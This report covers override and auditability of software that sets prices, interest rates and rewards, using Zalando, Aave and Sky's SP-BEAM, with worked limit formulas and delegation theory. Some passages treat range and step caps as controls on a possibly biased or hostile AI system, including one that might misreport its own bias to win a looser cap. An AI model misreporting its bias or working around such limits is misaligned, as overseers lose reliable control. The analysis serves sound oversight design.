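# Human override and auditability of AI systems that set prices, rates and rewards

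## How software comes to set a price, a rate or a reward

Companies have long used software to suggest prices, with a person deciding what to charge. In a growing number of businesses, software now sets the price, interest rate, rate of pay or reward itself, and people step in only when they disagree. Online retailers, ride-hailing companies and blockchain lending programs work this way, and some experimenters have let language models run small shops. Human override means a person can replace the software's number with a different one. Auditability means someone outside the process can later work out how the software set the number and whether it followed the rules its owners had approved.

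A parameter is a number that governs many transactions at once, so changing it affects everyone involved in them. A program that advises a judge on bail, by contrast, deals with one defendant at a time. If it errs, it harms that defendant, who can ask a court to look again. In September 2026 LlamaRisk, a firm that manages financial risk for the lending program Aave, recommended raising the base interest rate on loans of USDe, a token designed to trade at one dollar, from 5% to 6% in five markets. Borrowers in those markets owed about $324 million in total, as the journalist Raphael Adrian reported in *Aave USDe-Zinsen*. People made this recommendation, but software had been setting other Aave rates until April of that year, and a rate affects the same borrowers whether people or software set it.

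People also react to a parameter, so whoever computes the next rate works from figures that the last rate helped to produce. Many of those borrowers had taken out USDe to convert it into sUSDe, a version that earns a yield. The yield was 4.72%, already less than the loans cost. A higher rate gives them another reason to close their positions, and Adrian noted that if enough of them did, the yield for the remaining holders could rise towards 5.3%.

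Shops have the same difficulty, because a retailer that cuts a price learns how much it sold at that price but not how much it would have sold at others. If it usually discounts products that sell badly, its records will associate low prices with poor sales, and a model that only looks for patterns may produce a wrong estimate of how discounts affect sales.

### The path of one price

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, describe the whole path at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. Take a pair of boots with a list price of €200, now selling at 20% off, or €160. (The stages below are mostly Zalando's; the figures for the boots are invented.)

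A statistical model uses records of prices, sales and stock to forecast how many pairs of the boots Zalando would sell next week, in a given country, at each of 15 possible discounts. Although Zalando has more than 50 million customers, it has limited sales data for most products, because only a small part of the range sells in quantity in any period and fashions change too fast to build up a long history. An optimiser then picks a discount between 0% and 70% for every product to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Since the target covers many products, the discount on the boots may depend on how well the coats are selling.

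Suppose the answer is 45% off, or €110. This is the proposal, the value a model outputs before any check or person has accepted it. An automatic check compares it with the limits. A range limit sets the lowest and highest values a parameter may take, and a step limit sets the largest change allowed in one update. If the step limit is 10 percentage points, raising the discount from 20% to 45% breaks it. The check can clamp the proposal, replacing it with the nearest permitted value, here 30% off, or €140. It can also reject the proposal, which leaves the boots at €160.

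Zalando has both types of limit, a maximum discount and a maximum week-on-week price change, but builds them into the optimiser. The optimiser considers only permitted discounts, so it would never propose the 45%. This makes auditing harder, because a separate check can record how often, and by how much, the model's proposals exceeded the limits, while an optimiser with built-in limits keeps no such record unless its engineers add one.

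A category manager, who follows one part of the fashion trade closely, then reviews the computed price and may override it, for example with a 35% discount that brings the price to €130. Zalando's category managers can only lower prices, and they choose a single discount for all countries, although the algorithm prices each country separately. The algorithm's price goes live unless a category manager intervenes, but a pricing manager must approve any override. The pricing manager looks only at the overall discount level in a country and approves or rejects products in batches that can run to thousands. In the period that Huelden and colleagues studied, overrides made up about 7% of daily price observations and about 15% of revenue.

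The value in force is the price customers currently pay, whoever or whatever set it. A shop needs one even in a week when the forecast fails to arrive. It might then keep last week's price or return to the list price, and somebody should choose this fallback value beforehand. Customers' purchases become inputs for the following week.

The last element is the decision log, a record of each proposal, its inputs, the checks on it, the outcome and the people involved. A list of final prices is not enough. Huelden and colleagues could rank managers' overrides by quality because they had both the manager's and the algorithm's number for each product, and could compare the profit margins that Zalando's forecasts predicted for the two.

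### Advice, auto-accept and direct setting

How much a firm has delegated depends on what happens when nobody acts. If the software only gives advice, the old value stays until a person adopts the new one. Suggested room rates work this way for hotel managers, as do recommended rents for landlords, at least formally. Under auto-accept, a user has turned on a setting that lets recommendations take effect without approval. Under direct setting, which Zalando's algorithm uses for prices, the design has no approval step, and a person who dislikes the number must change it.

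When no one intervenes, auto-accept and direct setting look identical to the customer, but they differ in who delegated the decision. With auto-accept, an individual user chose to stop reviewing recommendations and can reverse that choice, while with direct setting the firm made the choice for everyone when it built the system. Advice can also be closer to the other two than it seems, because a manager who approves several thousand recommendations with one click has exercised little judgement about any of them.

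The kind of software also matters, mainly because it affects what an auditor can check. A statistical model, such as Zalando's forecaster, estimates relationships from past data. To check one of its outputs, an auditor needs the inputs and the version of the model that produced it. *From Rules to Rewards* (2025) studies a related approach, reinforcement learning, for lending rates. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to get a higher score.

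A rule-based controller applies a written formula. In 2026 LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* set out one for tokens that, like a zero-coupon bond, pay a fixed amount on a fixed date. Every hour the controller compares the price that Aave records for the token with the market price. If the gap has reached a threshold, and enough time has passed since the last change, it computes a new yearly discount rate d:

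d = (1 − e^(−rτ)) / τ

Here r is a smoothed market interest rate and τ is the time to maturity in years. If r is 8% and maturity is six months away, d is 7.84%. Anyone with both inputs can check this on a pocket calculator, but a limit on downward price moves may keep the value actually used below the calculated one.

A language model produces text, and a price reaches customers when another program extracts the figure from that text and applies it. The model's instructions can be ordinary sentences, and it may answer the same question differently each time, so repeating the question is a weak test of where a past price came from. Language models can also help write the code that sets prices. In February 2026, according to Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave*, an update that an AI system had helped to write led ordinary code in the lending program Moonwell to value a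 token at $1.12 instead of around $2,200.

Real systems mix these types. Zalando feeds a statistical forecast into an optimiser with fixed constraints. LlamaRisk's comment on *[ARFC] Interest Rate Curve Risk Oracle* describes how a tool for setting one of Aave's interest rate parameters combined demand modelling with constrained optimisation.

### Lending protocols, collateral and liquidation

Much of the public evidence about software that sets parameters comes from lending protocols, especially Aave. A lending protocol is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read. According to Blockworks' *Aave Token Transparency Filing*, depositors put assets into shared pools, and borrowers borrow from them after pledging collateral worth more than the loan. The protocol relies on being able to sell the collateral and does not assess whether a borrower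 is likely to repay.

The protocol tracks each loan through a ratio that Aave's users call the health factor:

health factor = (units of collateral × recorded price × liquidation threshold) / debt

When the health factor falls below 1, other users may force a sale of the collateral, known as a liquidation. A borrower with $10,000 of collateral, a liquidation threshold of 80% and a debt of $7,800 has a health factor of 8,000/7,800, or about 1.03. If the collateral's recorded price drops by 2.85%, the factor falls to just under 1 and the borrower can lose collateral. In March 2026, a faulty update caused a drop of that size in one asset's recorded price on Aave.

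Software also sets a reward in liquidation. Whoever repays the debt receives collateral worth the same amount plus a liquidation bonus. If the protocol records a price of 0.97 for a token and the liquidator can sell it for only 0.95, the bonus must be at least 0.97/0.95 − 1, or about 2.1%, for the liquidator to break even. If the bonus is too small, bad loans may not be liquidated, and if it is too large, the borrower loses more than necessary.

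### The interest curve

Aave's interest rates depend on utilization, the share of a pool that borrowers have taken out. High utilization is a danger to depositors, because when all the money is out on loan they cannot withdraw. Aave's *Borrow Interest Rate* explains that low rates are meant to encourage borrowing when money is plentiful, and high rates to bring in repayments and new deposits when it is scarce. The curve therefore has a bend at a target utilization, the kink. With u for utilization and k for the kink, Aave gives the borrowing rate r as

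r = base + slope1 × u/k, for u up to k

r = base + slope1 + slope2 × (u − k)/(1 − k), for u above k

Many pools have a base rate of zero, which reduces the second line to r = slope1 + slope2 × (u − k)/(1 − k). Despite their names, the slopes are amounts added to the interest rate. *Leveraged positions on decentralized lending platforms* (2026) gives the rate at the kink as the base plus slope1, and the rate at full utilization as the base plus both slopes.

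*Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (2025) puts the typical kink at around 90% utilization. If slope1 is 5%, slope2 is 40% and there is no base rate, borrowers in a pool with $100 million in deposits and $90 million on loan pay 5%. If one depositor then withdraws $5 million, utilization rises to 94.7% and the rate to about 24%, even though no borrower has done anything. Large, sudden withdrawals like this were one reason for Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles*, a proposal to let software adjust the steep part of the curve.

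The curve is itself a rule-based controller that recalculates the rate as deposits and loans change, and a second system or a person may alter the parameters that set its shape. The same alteration can affect borrowers in different markets unequally. The September 2026 recommendation for USDe was to raise the base rate by one percentage point and cut slope1 by one point. Below the kink, a borrower's rate would therefore rise by 1 − u/k points, where u is the share of the pool on loan and k is the share at which the kink occurs. In the market on the Avalanche blockchain, with 69.9% of the pool on loan, the modelled rise was 0.13 points, which fits a kink at about 80%. In Aave's main market, where borrowers had taken a smaller share, it was 0.64 points.

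### Votes, risk stewards and risk oracles

Holders of Aave's token control these parameters through a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, which takes decisions by token vote). A proposal normally goes through a forum discussion, a preliminary vote and then a binding vote on the blockchain. *From Rules to Rewards* reports that Aave's governance used such proposals to change rate curves and collateral settings after the market panic of November 2022. The procedure is slow for a protocol as large as Aave, which has hundreds of markets and thousands of variables by the count of its former risk manager, Chaos Labs.

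Aave's answer was the risk steward, a contract that lets an approved party change certain parameters within fixed limits and without a vote. When Chaos Labs proposed automation, the version in use could only raise caps on deposits and loans, to at most double their current level. Chaos Labs then added the risk oracle, software outside the blockchain that computes new values and submits them to the protocol. In the pilot, a person still confirmed every recommendation before it took effect. Later the Aave DAO voted on an arrangement for one market that let anyone trigger a valid update without approval. The justification was that limits on the size and timing of changes gave enough protection.

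Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* shows that by late 2025 approved oracles covered both slopes of the interest curve for certain assets, deposit and loan caps, and the liquidation thresholds and bonuses of some bond-like tokens. The stages are the same as in the boots example. The oracle submits a proposal, a contract checks the time since the last change and any limits on that parameter, and a second contract writes the accepted number into the protocol. Chaos Labs' founder said in March 2026 that its oracles had handled more than 3,000 parameters, a figure that comes only from the company.

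That period has ended, at least for now. Chaos Labs left, and its oracles have published nothing since 8 April 2026, according to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026). LlamaRisk has since set the parameters by hand through the risk stewards, and Aave Labs, the protocol's main developer, must also sign. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026) for August lists 13 such proposals and reports that the new controller for bond-like tokens was in place on Ethereum but still awaited a vote on activation. Aave's newer version also allows outside curators. According to CoinGape's *Aave V4 Goes Live on Ethereum as Sentora Becomes First External Curator*, the firm Sentora chooses interest rates and risk parameters for three separate markets, with a 48-hour delay on changes that increase risk.

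### What a public ledger adds, and what it leaves out

Every change to an Aave parameter is recorded on the blockchain with its time and the account that made it, and the reasons are often posted on a public forum. LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026), a notice dated 18 July, recommends raising one deposit cap for USDe from 751.2 million to 902 million because depositors had already filled 99.4% of it. An outsider can look up the old number, the new number and the limits, and then see what borrowers did. Zalando's customers, by contrast, see the price but cannot tell whether an algorithm or a manager chose it. Researchers know how the two interact because Zalando employees ran the study.

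But the blockchain does not show how a risk oracle arrived at its number. LlamaRisk complained that Chaos Labs' model was a closed box and said that some values in force had departed from the published method. LlamaRisk says it had already found undisclosed gaps in one oracle's method in February 2026, before Chaos Labs left. In its April statement against the closed model, LlamaRisk also asked for a larger budget to take over Chaos Labs' work, so its complaint deserves some caution. Nobody could confirm or refute the complaint from the blockchain alone.

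Lending protocols are an imperfect guide to shops and landlords in other ways. Their limits are written in code that the operator cannot quietly relax, whereas a retailer can change its limits without telling anyone. Many of the protocols' borrowers are traders on thin margins, who watch rates far more closely than most people watch shop prices. Lending mistakes are also harder to undo. A shop can correct a bad price the following week, but a borrower whose collateral the protocol has sold must hope for compensation.

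## Limits on range, step and frequency, and how wide to set them

An operator who lets software set parameters still has to decide which ones it may change, how far, and how quickly. Operators usually combine several limits because each one alone leaves some changes unrestricted.

A range limit stops absurd values, such as Moonwell's faulty price of $1.12, which a floor of $1,000 would have blocked. But it lets through any wrong value inside the range, however sudden the change, so a rate allowed to vary between 2% and 30% can go from one end to the other in a single update. A step limit prevents that jump but not a long series of small moves in the same direction, which a program could make within a minute if no rule limits how often it can update.

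The minimum interval is the shortest time allowed between two updates. Together with the step limit, it caps how fast a value can change, and it gives people a chance to look at one change before the next arrives. But if a wrong value gets through, it has to stay until the interval has passed. Finally, a list of permitted parameters stops the software from changing any parameter that nobody has reviewed for automation, but it does not limit the values of the parameters on it.

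### Sky's limits and their audit

Sky, the lending protocol formerly called MakerDAO, uses all of these limits in a contract called SP-BEAM (Stability Parameter Bounded External Access Module). Sky charges interest to people who borrow its dollar token, USDS, and pays savings rates to people who deposit it. It used to change these rates only by vote, normally every other week. According to Block Analitica, which wrote about the module in collaboration with Sky, this delay could lead to larger rate changes when markets were volatile, and extra votes took a lot of work.

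Under SP-BEAM, an adviser proposes a new rate on Sky's public forum, a facilitator reviews it, and an approved operator submits it to the contract. People carry out these steps, but the contract checks only the numbers, the timing and the account that sent them, so it would constrain a program in the same way.

In April 2025 Sky (2025) asked token holders to approve the first settings. Eight borrowing rates and one savings rate had a floor of 2%, a ceiling of 30%, a maximum step of 4 percentage points and a minimum interval of 16 hours between steps. A rate therefore needs seven steps to rise from the floor to the ceiling. The operator can take the first step at once but must wait 16 hours before each of the other six, so the full rise takes at least 96 hours. Another four rates had a floor of zero, so their full rise takes eight steps and at least 112 hours. Token holders can still change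 any rate by any amount through an ordinary vote, but at that time the change did not take effect until 18 hours after the vote passed.

The security firm ChainSecurity examined the code before the vote. Its report, *Code Assessment of the SP-BEAM Module Smart Contracts* (2025), treats the operator as only partly trusted. According to the report, a dishonest operator could at worst move rates anywhere within the limits and perhaps trade on the changes, which makes the limits the main protection.

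The first version of the code let operators exceed the step limit by listing the same rate more than once in a batch of changes. The contract compared each entry with the value left by the previous one, so two entries could move a rate by two steps in one update. In ChainSecurity's example, a rate of 10% with a step limit of 10 points goes to 20% and then to 30% in a single batch. Under the April settings, seven entries would have raised a rate from 2% to 30% at once. The developers fixed this by requiring the entries in a batch to follow a strict order, which rules out duplicates.

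The contract still deliberately allows one exception to the step limit. Suppose a savings rate is 10% and governance sets a new range of 12% to 14% with a step limit of one point. If the step were measured from the current rate, the operator could not move the rate at all, because the nearest allowed value is two points away. The contract now measures the step from the nearest end of the range, which here is 12%. The operator can therefore raise the rate to 12%, or as high as 13%, three points above the old rate despite the one-point limit.

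ChainSecurity also found that the first version accepted updates for types of collateral that had no limits yet. An operator could have used this to block a scheduled vote to add a new type. After the fix, the contract accepts updates only for types for which governance has set a step.

Sky accepted a third defect. An update that resubmits the current values changes nothing but still restarts the 16-hour interval. A hostile operator or a buggy program could keep the fast route closed this way, though token holders could still vote.

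The interval also covers all the rates together, and ChainSecurity noted that this could delay a change that makes Sky safer. A higher savings rate costs Sky money, while a higher borrowing rate brings money in. An operator who has just changed the savings rate must wait 16 hours before changing the borrowing rate, even if the second change is urgent. A separate interval for each rate would avoid this but allow more total change per day.

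### Absolute and relative steps at Aave

Aave's risk stewards use step limits, intervals and a list of permitted parameters. The original settings, in BGD Labs' *[ARFC]. Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation*, included no highest or lowest values, so a parameter could move any distance given enough steps, except where the lending protocol's own code prevents it. (BGD Labs was a firm that wrote code for the Aave DAO.)

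Step limits are either absolute or relative. An absolute limit is a number of percentage points. If the limit is 5 points and borrowers can currently borrow up to 65% of the value of their collateral, the steward can change that maximum to anything between 60% and 70%. A relative limit is a share of the current value. With a limit of 50%, the steward can change a deposit cap of 1 million tokens to anything between 500,000 and 1.5 million.

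Relative limits are practical for deposit caps, which differ enormously between assets, but the changes compound. Aave allowed the stewards to change caps by up to 100% every three days, so a cap could double immediately and again after three, six and nine days, reaching 16 times its original size. Relative limits also make decreases harder to reverse than increases. If each step is limited to 50%, an operator who wrongly halves a cap needs two steps to restore it, because the first brings it back to only 75% of its original size, while a wrong increase of 50% takes one step to undo. A cap of zero cannot be raised by a relative step at all. To make errors in both directions equally easy to reverse, a designer can instead let the software multiply or divide by the same factor.

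Most of Aave's other limits were absolute, with an interval of three days. The interest curve's base rate and slope1 could each move by up to 0.5 points, slope2, the steep part, by up to 5, and the liquidation threshold by up to 0.25. In March 2025 token holders voted to widen several of these limits, with about 783,000 votes in favour and about two against. The proposal, ACI's *[ARFC] Risk Steward Parameter Updates Phase 3* (2025), doubled the steps for the base rate, slope1 and the liquidation threshold, and raised the step for slope2 from 5 points to 20.

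The limits apply to each parameter separately, but borrowers in a fully lent-out pool pay the sum of the base rate and both slopes. Under the wider limits, a steward could raise the borrowing rate by 1 + 1 + 20 = 22 percentage points in a day without breaking any limit.

ACI, a service provider to the DAO, justified the change by citing several months of successful operation and the time technical staff spent on reviews. Saving that time is a fair argument. The months without trouble are weaker evidence, because the limits exist to guard against rare failures, and a short record would probably look the same whether the limits were wide or narrow. It would have been more useful to know how often the old limits had held back a change that later proved right.

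Aave's first automated steward had a narrower scope, since it could change only the interest curve for wrapped ether in one market, but its minimum interval was apparently one day instead of three. Chaos Labs' later description of the same pilot mentions daily updates but then gives an interval of three days, so the actual limit has to be confirmed in the contract.

Every further automation needed its own copy of the steward contracts, and Chaos Labs and BGD Labs admitted that it could be hard to keep track of which stewards were active and under which constraints. Their Agent Hub, which token holders backed in a preliminary vote in November 2025, keeps the minimum intervals for all automated updates on a given blockchain in one contract. Each type of update has its own small contract, called an agent, with permission for that update only. To enforce numerical limits, agents can share a piece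 of code called RangeValidationModule, which checks whether a proposed value lies within an allowed range around a reference value supplied by the agent. If the reference is the value in force, this check limits the step, despite the module's name. Governance can set a default limit for all markets and different limits for particular markets.

### How far a parameter can drift before someone notices

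Suppose the software begins to move a parameter in the wrong direction and takes the largest permitted step every time. The first bad update happens immediately. If the minimum interval is T and people notice the problem after a delay D, the software can make another bad update at the end of each complete interval within D. Writing ⌊D/T⌋ for the whole number of intervals in the delay, the worst drift is

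worst drift = step × (1 + ⌊D/T⌋)

If Sky's staff take 12 hours to notice a bad rate, it can move by up to 4 points in that time. It can move by up to 8 points in 24 hours and 20 in three days. When the step limit is relative, the number of steps becomes an exponent, so a limit of 100% allows growth by a factor of 2 to the power 1 + ⌊D/T⌋.

| Parameter | Largest step | Minimum interval | Worst drift if people notice after 7 days |
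|---|---|---|---|
| Sky savings rate, starting at 2% | 4 points | 16 hours | 28 points (44 without the range limit) |
| Aave slope1, manual steward, original limits | 0.5 points | 3 days | 1.5 points |
| Aave slope1, automated pilot | 0.5 points | 1 day | 4 points |
| Aave slope2, original limits | 5 points | 3 days | 15 points |
| Aave slope2, limits approved in March 2025 | 20 points | 3 days | 60 points |
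| Aave deposit cap | doubling | 3 days | 8 times the original |

The range limit only matters in the first row, where it stops the drift at 30%. It is worth having even when the step limit looks strict, because only the range limit stops the drift if nobody notices.

An operator can also use the formula in reverse, to work out how quickly someone must notice an error. If Sky's managers could tolerate an error of 8 points but not 12, then under its settings someone would have to notice within 32 hours, when the third step would bring the error to 12. That may be difficult over a weekend.

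The delay is the hardest number to estimate. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) simulated a trading program with a fixed limit on the size of its positions. After 300 periods, the simulation changed the program to react six times as strongly to trading costs as before. All its positions stayed within the limit, so the limit gave no warning. A monitor that could rerun the program's decisions with different inputs raised an alarm 7 periods after the change. A second monitor, which used only the recorded costs and decisions, took 55. If a program could take one step per period, those delays would allow at most 8 steps of drift in the first case and 56 in the second. The data were artificial and the program did not move steadily in one direction, so these are upper bounds, but they show how much a limit depends on monitoring.

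Smaller steps reduce drift less than the formula suggests, because people take longer to notice small changes than large ones. Halving the step halves the drift only if the delay stays the same. Splitting a step into smaller, more frequent ones, such as 1 point every 4 hours instead of 4 points every 16 hours, allows the same long-run speed. The worst drift is never larger and is often smaller, but an operator who needs to move 4 points right away has to wait 12 hours to complete the change.

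### What tight limits cost

When a large withdrawal drains a pool, the interest curve automatically raises the borrowing rate within moments. If the curve is too flat to attract repayments, the operator will want to steepen it just as fast. Aave's limits would make this too slow to help much in a panic that lasts an afternoon. Raising slope2 from 40% to 100% took 12 steps and 33 days under the original limits, and three steps and six days under the wider ones.

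*Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) describes this mismatch for any rule that delays changes to a lending protocol's parameters. The value and composition of the collateral can change continuously while the parameters stay locked, and the difference can be large enough to decide whether the lender remains solvent. The paper suggests combining long delays with emergency powers that governance approves beforehand. These powers would let a person or program tighten lending terms, for example by raising rates or lowering caps, but not loosen them. SP-BEAM has no such exception to its interval, although Sky can halt the module, as the section on fallback values explains.

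Tightening by lowering the liquidation threshold protects depositors but can push borrowers into forced sales. The borrower in the earlier example, who owes $7,800 against $10,000 of collateral, risks liquidation once the threshold falls from 80% to below 78%. If it falls by half a point every three days, this happens at the fifth step, 12 days after the first. At Aave's original quarter of a point, it takes 24 days. The slow pace gives the borrower time to repay, which helps even when the operator is right to lower the threshold. An emergency power that skips the step limit takes away that time.

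One-sided limits can also favour whoever sets them. A landlord's software might be allowed to raise rents quickly but lower them only slowly, which is why symmetric limits on rent changes matter in the RealPage case, covered later. Step limits can also cause errors, as one did on Aave in March 2026.

### The economic theory of delegation

Operators like Sky and Aave have mostly set these limits by judgement. Economists have studied the general problem, which they call delegation, since the late 1970s. A principal has authority over a decision, but an agent knows more about it and wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent to do what the principal wants, so it announces a set of permitted actions and lets the agent choose among them.

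Bengt Holmström, who first analysed the problem, argued that in practice such sets are usually intervals, with everything between two end points allowed. Amador and Bagwell (2013) cite this as a reason to find out when an interval is the best choice. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano had given conditions for this in 1991. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) surveys applications since then, which include spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and limits on tariffs.

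In the standard case, the right value of the parameter, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent sees θ. The principal's loss is the squared error, (a − θ)², where a is the value the agent sets. The agent would like to set θ + b, where b is a constant bias between 0 and 1/2.

If the principal imposes a cap c, the agent sets θ + b whenever this is below the cap, and otherwise sets c. For values of θ up to c − b, the loss is b². For higher values it is (c − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives the expected loss

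L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3

and its derivative is

L′(c) = b² − (1 − c)²

The derivative is zero at c = 1 − b, where the loss is smallest. Substituting this value gives

L(1 − b) = b² − 4b³/3

With no cap, the agent is always wrong by b, so the loss is b². If the agent has no discretion, the principal does best by setting the value to 1/2 in every case, which gives a loss of 1/12, the variance of θ.

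| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

With a bias of 0.1, almost all the benefit comes from letting the agent decide. Delegation without a cap cuts the loss by 88% compared with no discretion, and adding the cap cuts the remaining loss by 13%. With a bias of 0.3, the cap matters much more. An agent with full discretion does slightly worse than a fixed value of 1/2, while an agent with a cap of 0.7 does clearly better than either. With a bias of 0.5, the cap is so low that the agent has no room to choose.

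When b is 0.1 and the cap is 0.9, the agent reaches the cap only if θ is above 0.8. The right value averages 0.9 when θ is between 0.8 and 1, so the cap is the best guess the principal could make in the cases where it applies.

The best set of permitted choices is not always an interval. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions under which it is, and show that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates one of these conditions. It multiplies the probability that the state is at most θ by the difference between what the agent wants at θ and what the principal would want on average over all states up to θ. If this product is strictly convex in θ, the best set is an interval, a single value or empty. In the standard case the product is θ(θ + b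 − θ/2) = θ²/2 + bθ, which is strictly convex.

Jia gives an example where a cap is not the best rule. Suppose the agent's bias b is 0.1 and the right value is either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability. The best cap is 1, but an agent who sees 0.5 will then choose 0.6, and the expected loss is 0.005. The principal does better to permit only 0.5 and 1. The agent who would like 0.6 now chooses 0.5, because it is closer than 1, and the loss is zero. A shop could similarly permit only a few discounts, say 20% and 50%, so that a small bias would not be enough to move the price from one to the other.

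The same reasoning applies to central banks. A central bank may know things about the economy that the public does not, but it may also be tempted to stimulate the economy with unexpected inflation. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) presents a model of this problem in which the solution is a legal cap on inflation. The stronger the temptation is relative to the importance of the bank's private information, the less discretion the bank should have, and in severe cases it should have none. Patrick Kehoe said in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion* that if the central bank has no special knowledge, society can simply tell it what to do.

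Kehoe's remark is relevant to rule-based controllers. A controller that applies a published formula, like LlamaRisk's for bond-like tokens, needs no discretion over the result, and limits on it guard against bad inputs and faulty code. Zalando's forecasting model, by contrast, contains information about demand that no manager could replace with a short formula, so a tight limit on it discards some of that information.

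### Software whose errors have no constant bias

This theory applies even to software that has no preferences. An agent who wants 0.95 and faces a cap of 0.9 chooses 0.9, and a contract that clamps a proposal of 0.95 to the same cap also produces 0.9. The assumption of a constant bias is harder to defend. A model's forecasts may be too high for coats and too low for boots, or accurate for months and then far off after a faulty update.

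The explanation of the cap suggests a more general rule for software whose proposals are capped. With squared loss, the best cap equals the average right value among the cases in which the software proposes more than the cap, whatever causes its errors. Raising the cap slightly changes only these cases, so the cap is too low if their average right value is above it and too high if that average is below it.

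Take software that is exactly right 99 times out of 100 and otherwise produces an absurdly high number, whatever the right value is. The average right value in the absurd cases is 1/2, so they pull the best cap down. In the remaining cases above the cap, the right value is on average (1 − c)/2 higher than the cap, so they push it up. The two forces balance when

0.01 × (c − 1/2) = 0.99 × (1 − c)² / 2

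which gives c = 10/11, or about 0.91. A failure once in a hundred times thus justifies nearly the same cap as a constant bias of 0.1.

The cap helps far more here, though. If the absurd number is 10, the expected loss is about 0.90 without a cap, more than ten times the loss from never using the software, and 0.0028 with one. A range limit improves a system that has a small steady bias but already works tolerably well, and it may be what makes a system with rare gross failures usable. Moonwell's price was a gross failure of this kind, but it was too low, which calls for a floor.

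An operator may also not know how biased the software is. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse an AI system that sees the right value perfectly but has an upward bias of unknown size. As long as none of the possible biases is larger than the resulting cap, the best cap is

c = 1 − √(mean² + variance)

where the mean and the variance are those of the operator's beliefs about the bias. If the bias is known, the variance is zero and the formula reduces to 1 − b. If it is either 0 or 0.2 with equal probability, the mean is still 0.1 but the cap falls from 0.90 to 0.86. Uncertainty alone is a reason for a tighter limit.

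Their result also covers systems that could report their own bias and receive a limit to match. No menu of limits does better than a single cap, because a strongly biased system would claim to be mildly biased to get the looser cap. This concern applies to capable agents that respond to incentives. An ordinary forecasting model does not misreport its bias strategically, and the operator can measure that bias by comparing old forecasts with later sales.

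The operator may be equally unsure how the right values are distributed. Jia considers an operator who knows only their average and wants the best possible result in the worst case. The best policy for this operator is to draw the cap at random and tell the agent the result, which works better than any fixed cap. Jia concedes that legal caps are rarely set at random. A random cap on prices or interest rates would also be hard to justify to a customer who paid more because of the draw.

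In the standard case the agent decides once, so the model gives a range limit but no guidance on steps or intervals. The drift formula provides some of that guidance, but it describes only the worst case and leaves out the benefit of fast, correct changes. No source here combines the two into a single rule for setting the range, step and interval.

### Limiting scope, totals and consequences

Instead of narrowing the range of every parameter, an operator can let the software set only those on a permitted list. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports this in general terms. Handing over every decision to an agent with different values is rational only if the difference is close to zero, but handing over particular kinds of problem can be rational with a moderate difference if the agent's knowledge or reach brings enough benefit.

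Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, reach a related conclusion about medical advice from an AI system that may be helpful or hostile. The designer cannot tell which, and can only control what share of patients the system's information can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the system receives information that singles out 1% of them, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. A larger share improves the best outcome but worsens the worst one. A parameter normally affects everyone, so an operator who wants this protection has to divide the customers first. Aave did so when it tried its first automated steward on one asset in one market.

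When software sets many parameters, a limit on the total can be better than a limit on each. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) analyzes a case with two actions and an agent who wants both to be too high. If the bias is 1/2 or more, separate limits leave the agent no discretion. The principal can instead fix the sum of the two actions and let the agent divide it, because both agree on how much higher one should be than the other. In the uniform case this halves the expected loss, from 1/6 to 1/12. For smaller biases, the best set of permitted actions has a more complicated shape.

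A retailer could apply the idea by limiting the average price increase across its products while the software sets how much each price rises. Zalando's pricing managers do something similar when they judge overrides by a country's overall discount level.

Aldridge and Krawciw propose limiting the consequences of each action directly, mainly in systems that deal with customers. Each action has an estimated consequence in money, such as the size of a refund or of a change in a credit limit. The system may act alone only if this amount is below a fixed ceiling. Larger actions go to a person for approval. The ceiling applies at any level of confidence, because a high-confidence decision can still be wrong. People outside the team that builds the system should set the ceiling.

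A second ceiling limits the combined size of all actions over a rolling period, so that the system cannot get around the first ceiling by taking many small actions. Increases and decreases both add to the total rather than cancelling out. If the total exceeds the ceiling, the system must stop acting alone until people have reviewed it.

Ordinary step limits treat a percentage point the same in every market, however much is on loan. A limit on the added yearly cost to borrowers would correct this. Raising a rate by one point costs borrowers $10,000 a year in a market with $1 million on loan, but $3.24 million a year across the five USDe markets, where they owed $324 million. A ceiling of $100,000 a year would let the software make the first change and send the second to a person.

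Aldridge and Krawciw did not test the ceilings, which are difficult to apply to parameters because the consequence of a change has to be estimated beforehand. A lending protocol's ledger is public, so the protocol can at least count the loans that a lower liquidation threshold would expose, but the forced sales may then lower the price of the collateral and expose more loans. A retailer would probably have to estimate the lost profit with the same demand model that generated the price. A fault in that model could lead the retailer to underestimate the loss and approve a bad price.

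## Language models that set prices: limits in instructions and limits in code

At Aave and Zalando, ordinary code enforces the limits, so a number outside them never takes effect. An operator who uses a language model can instead write the limit as a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "Never sell below cost."

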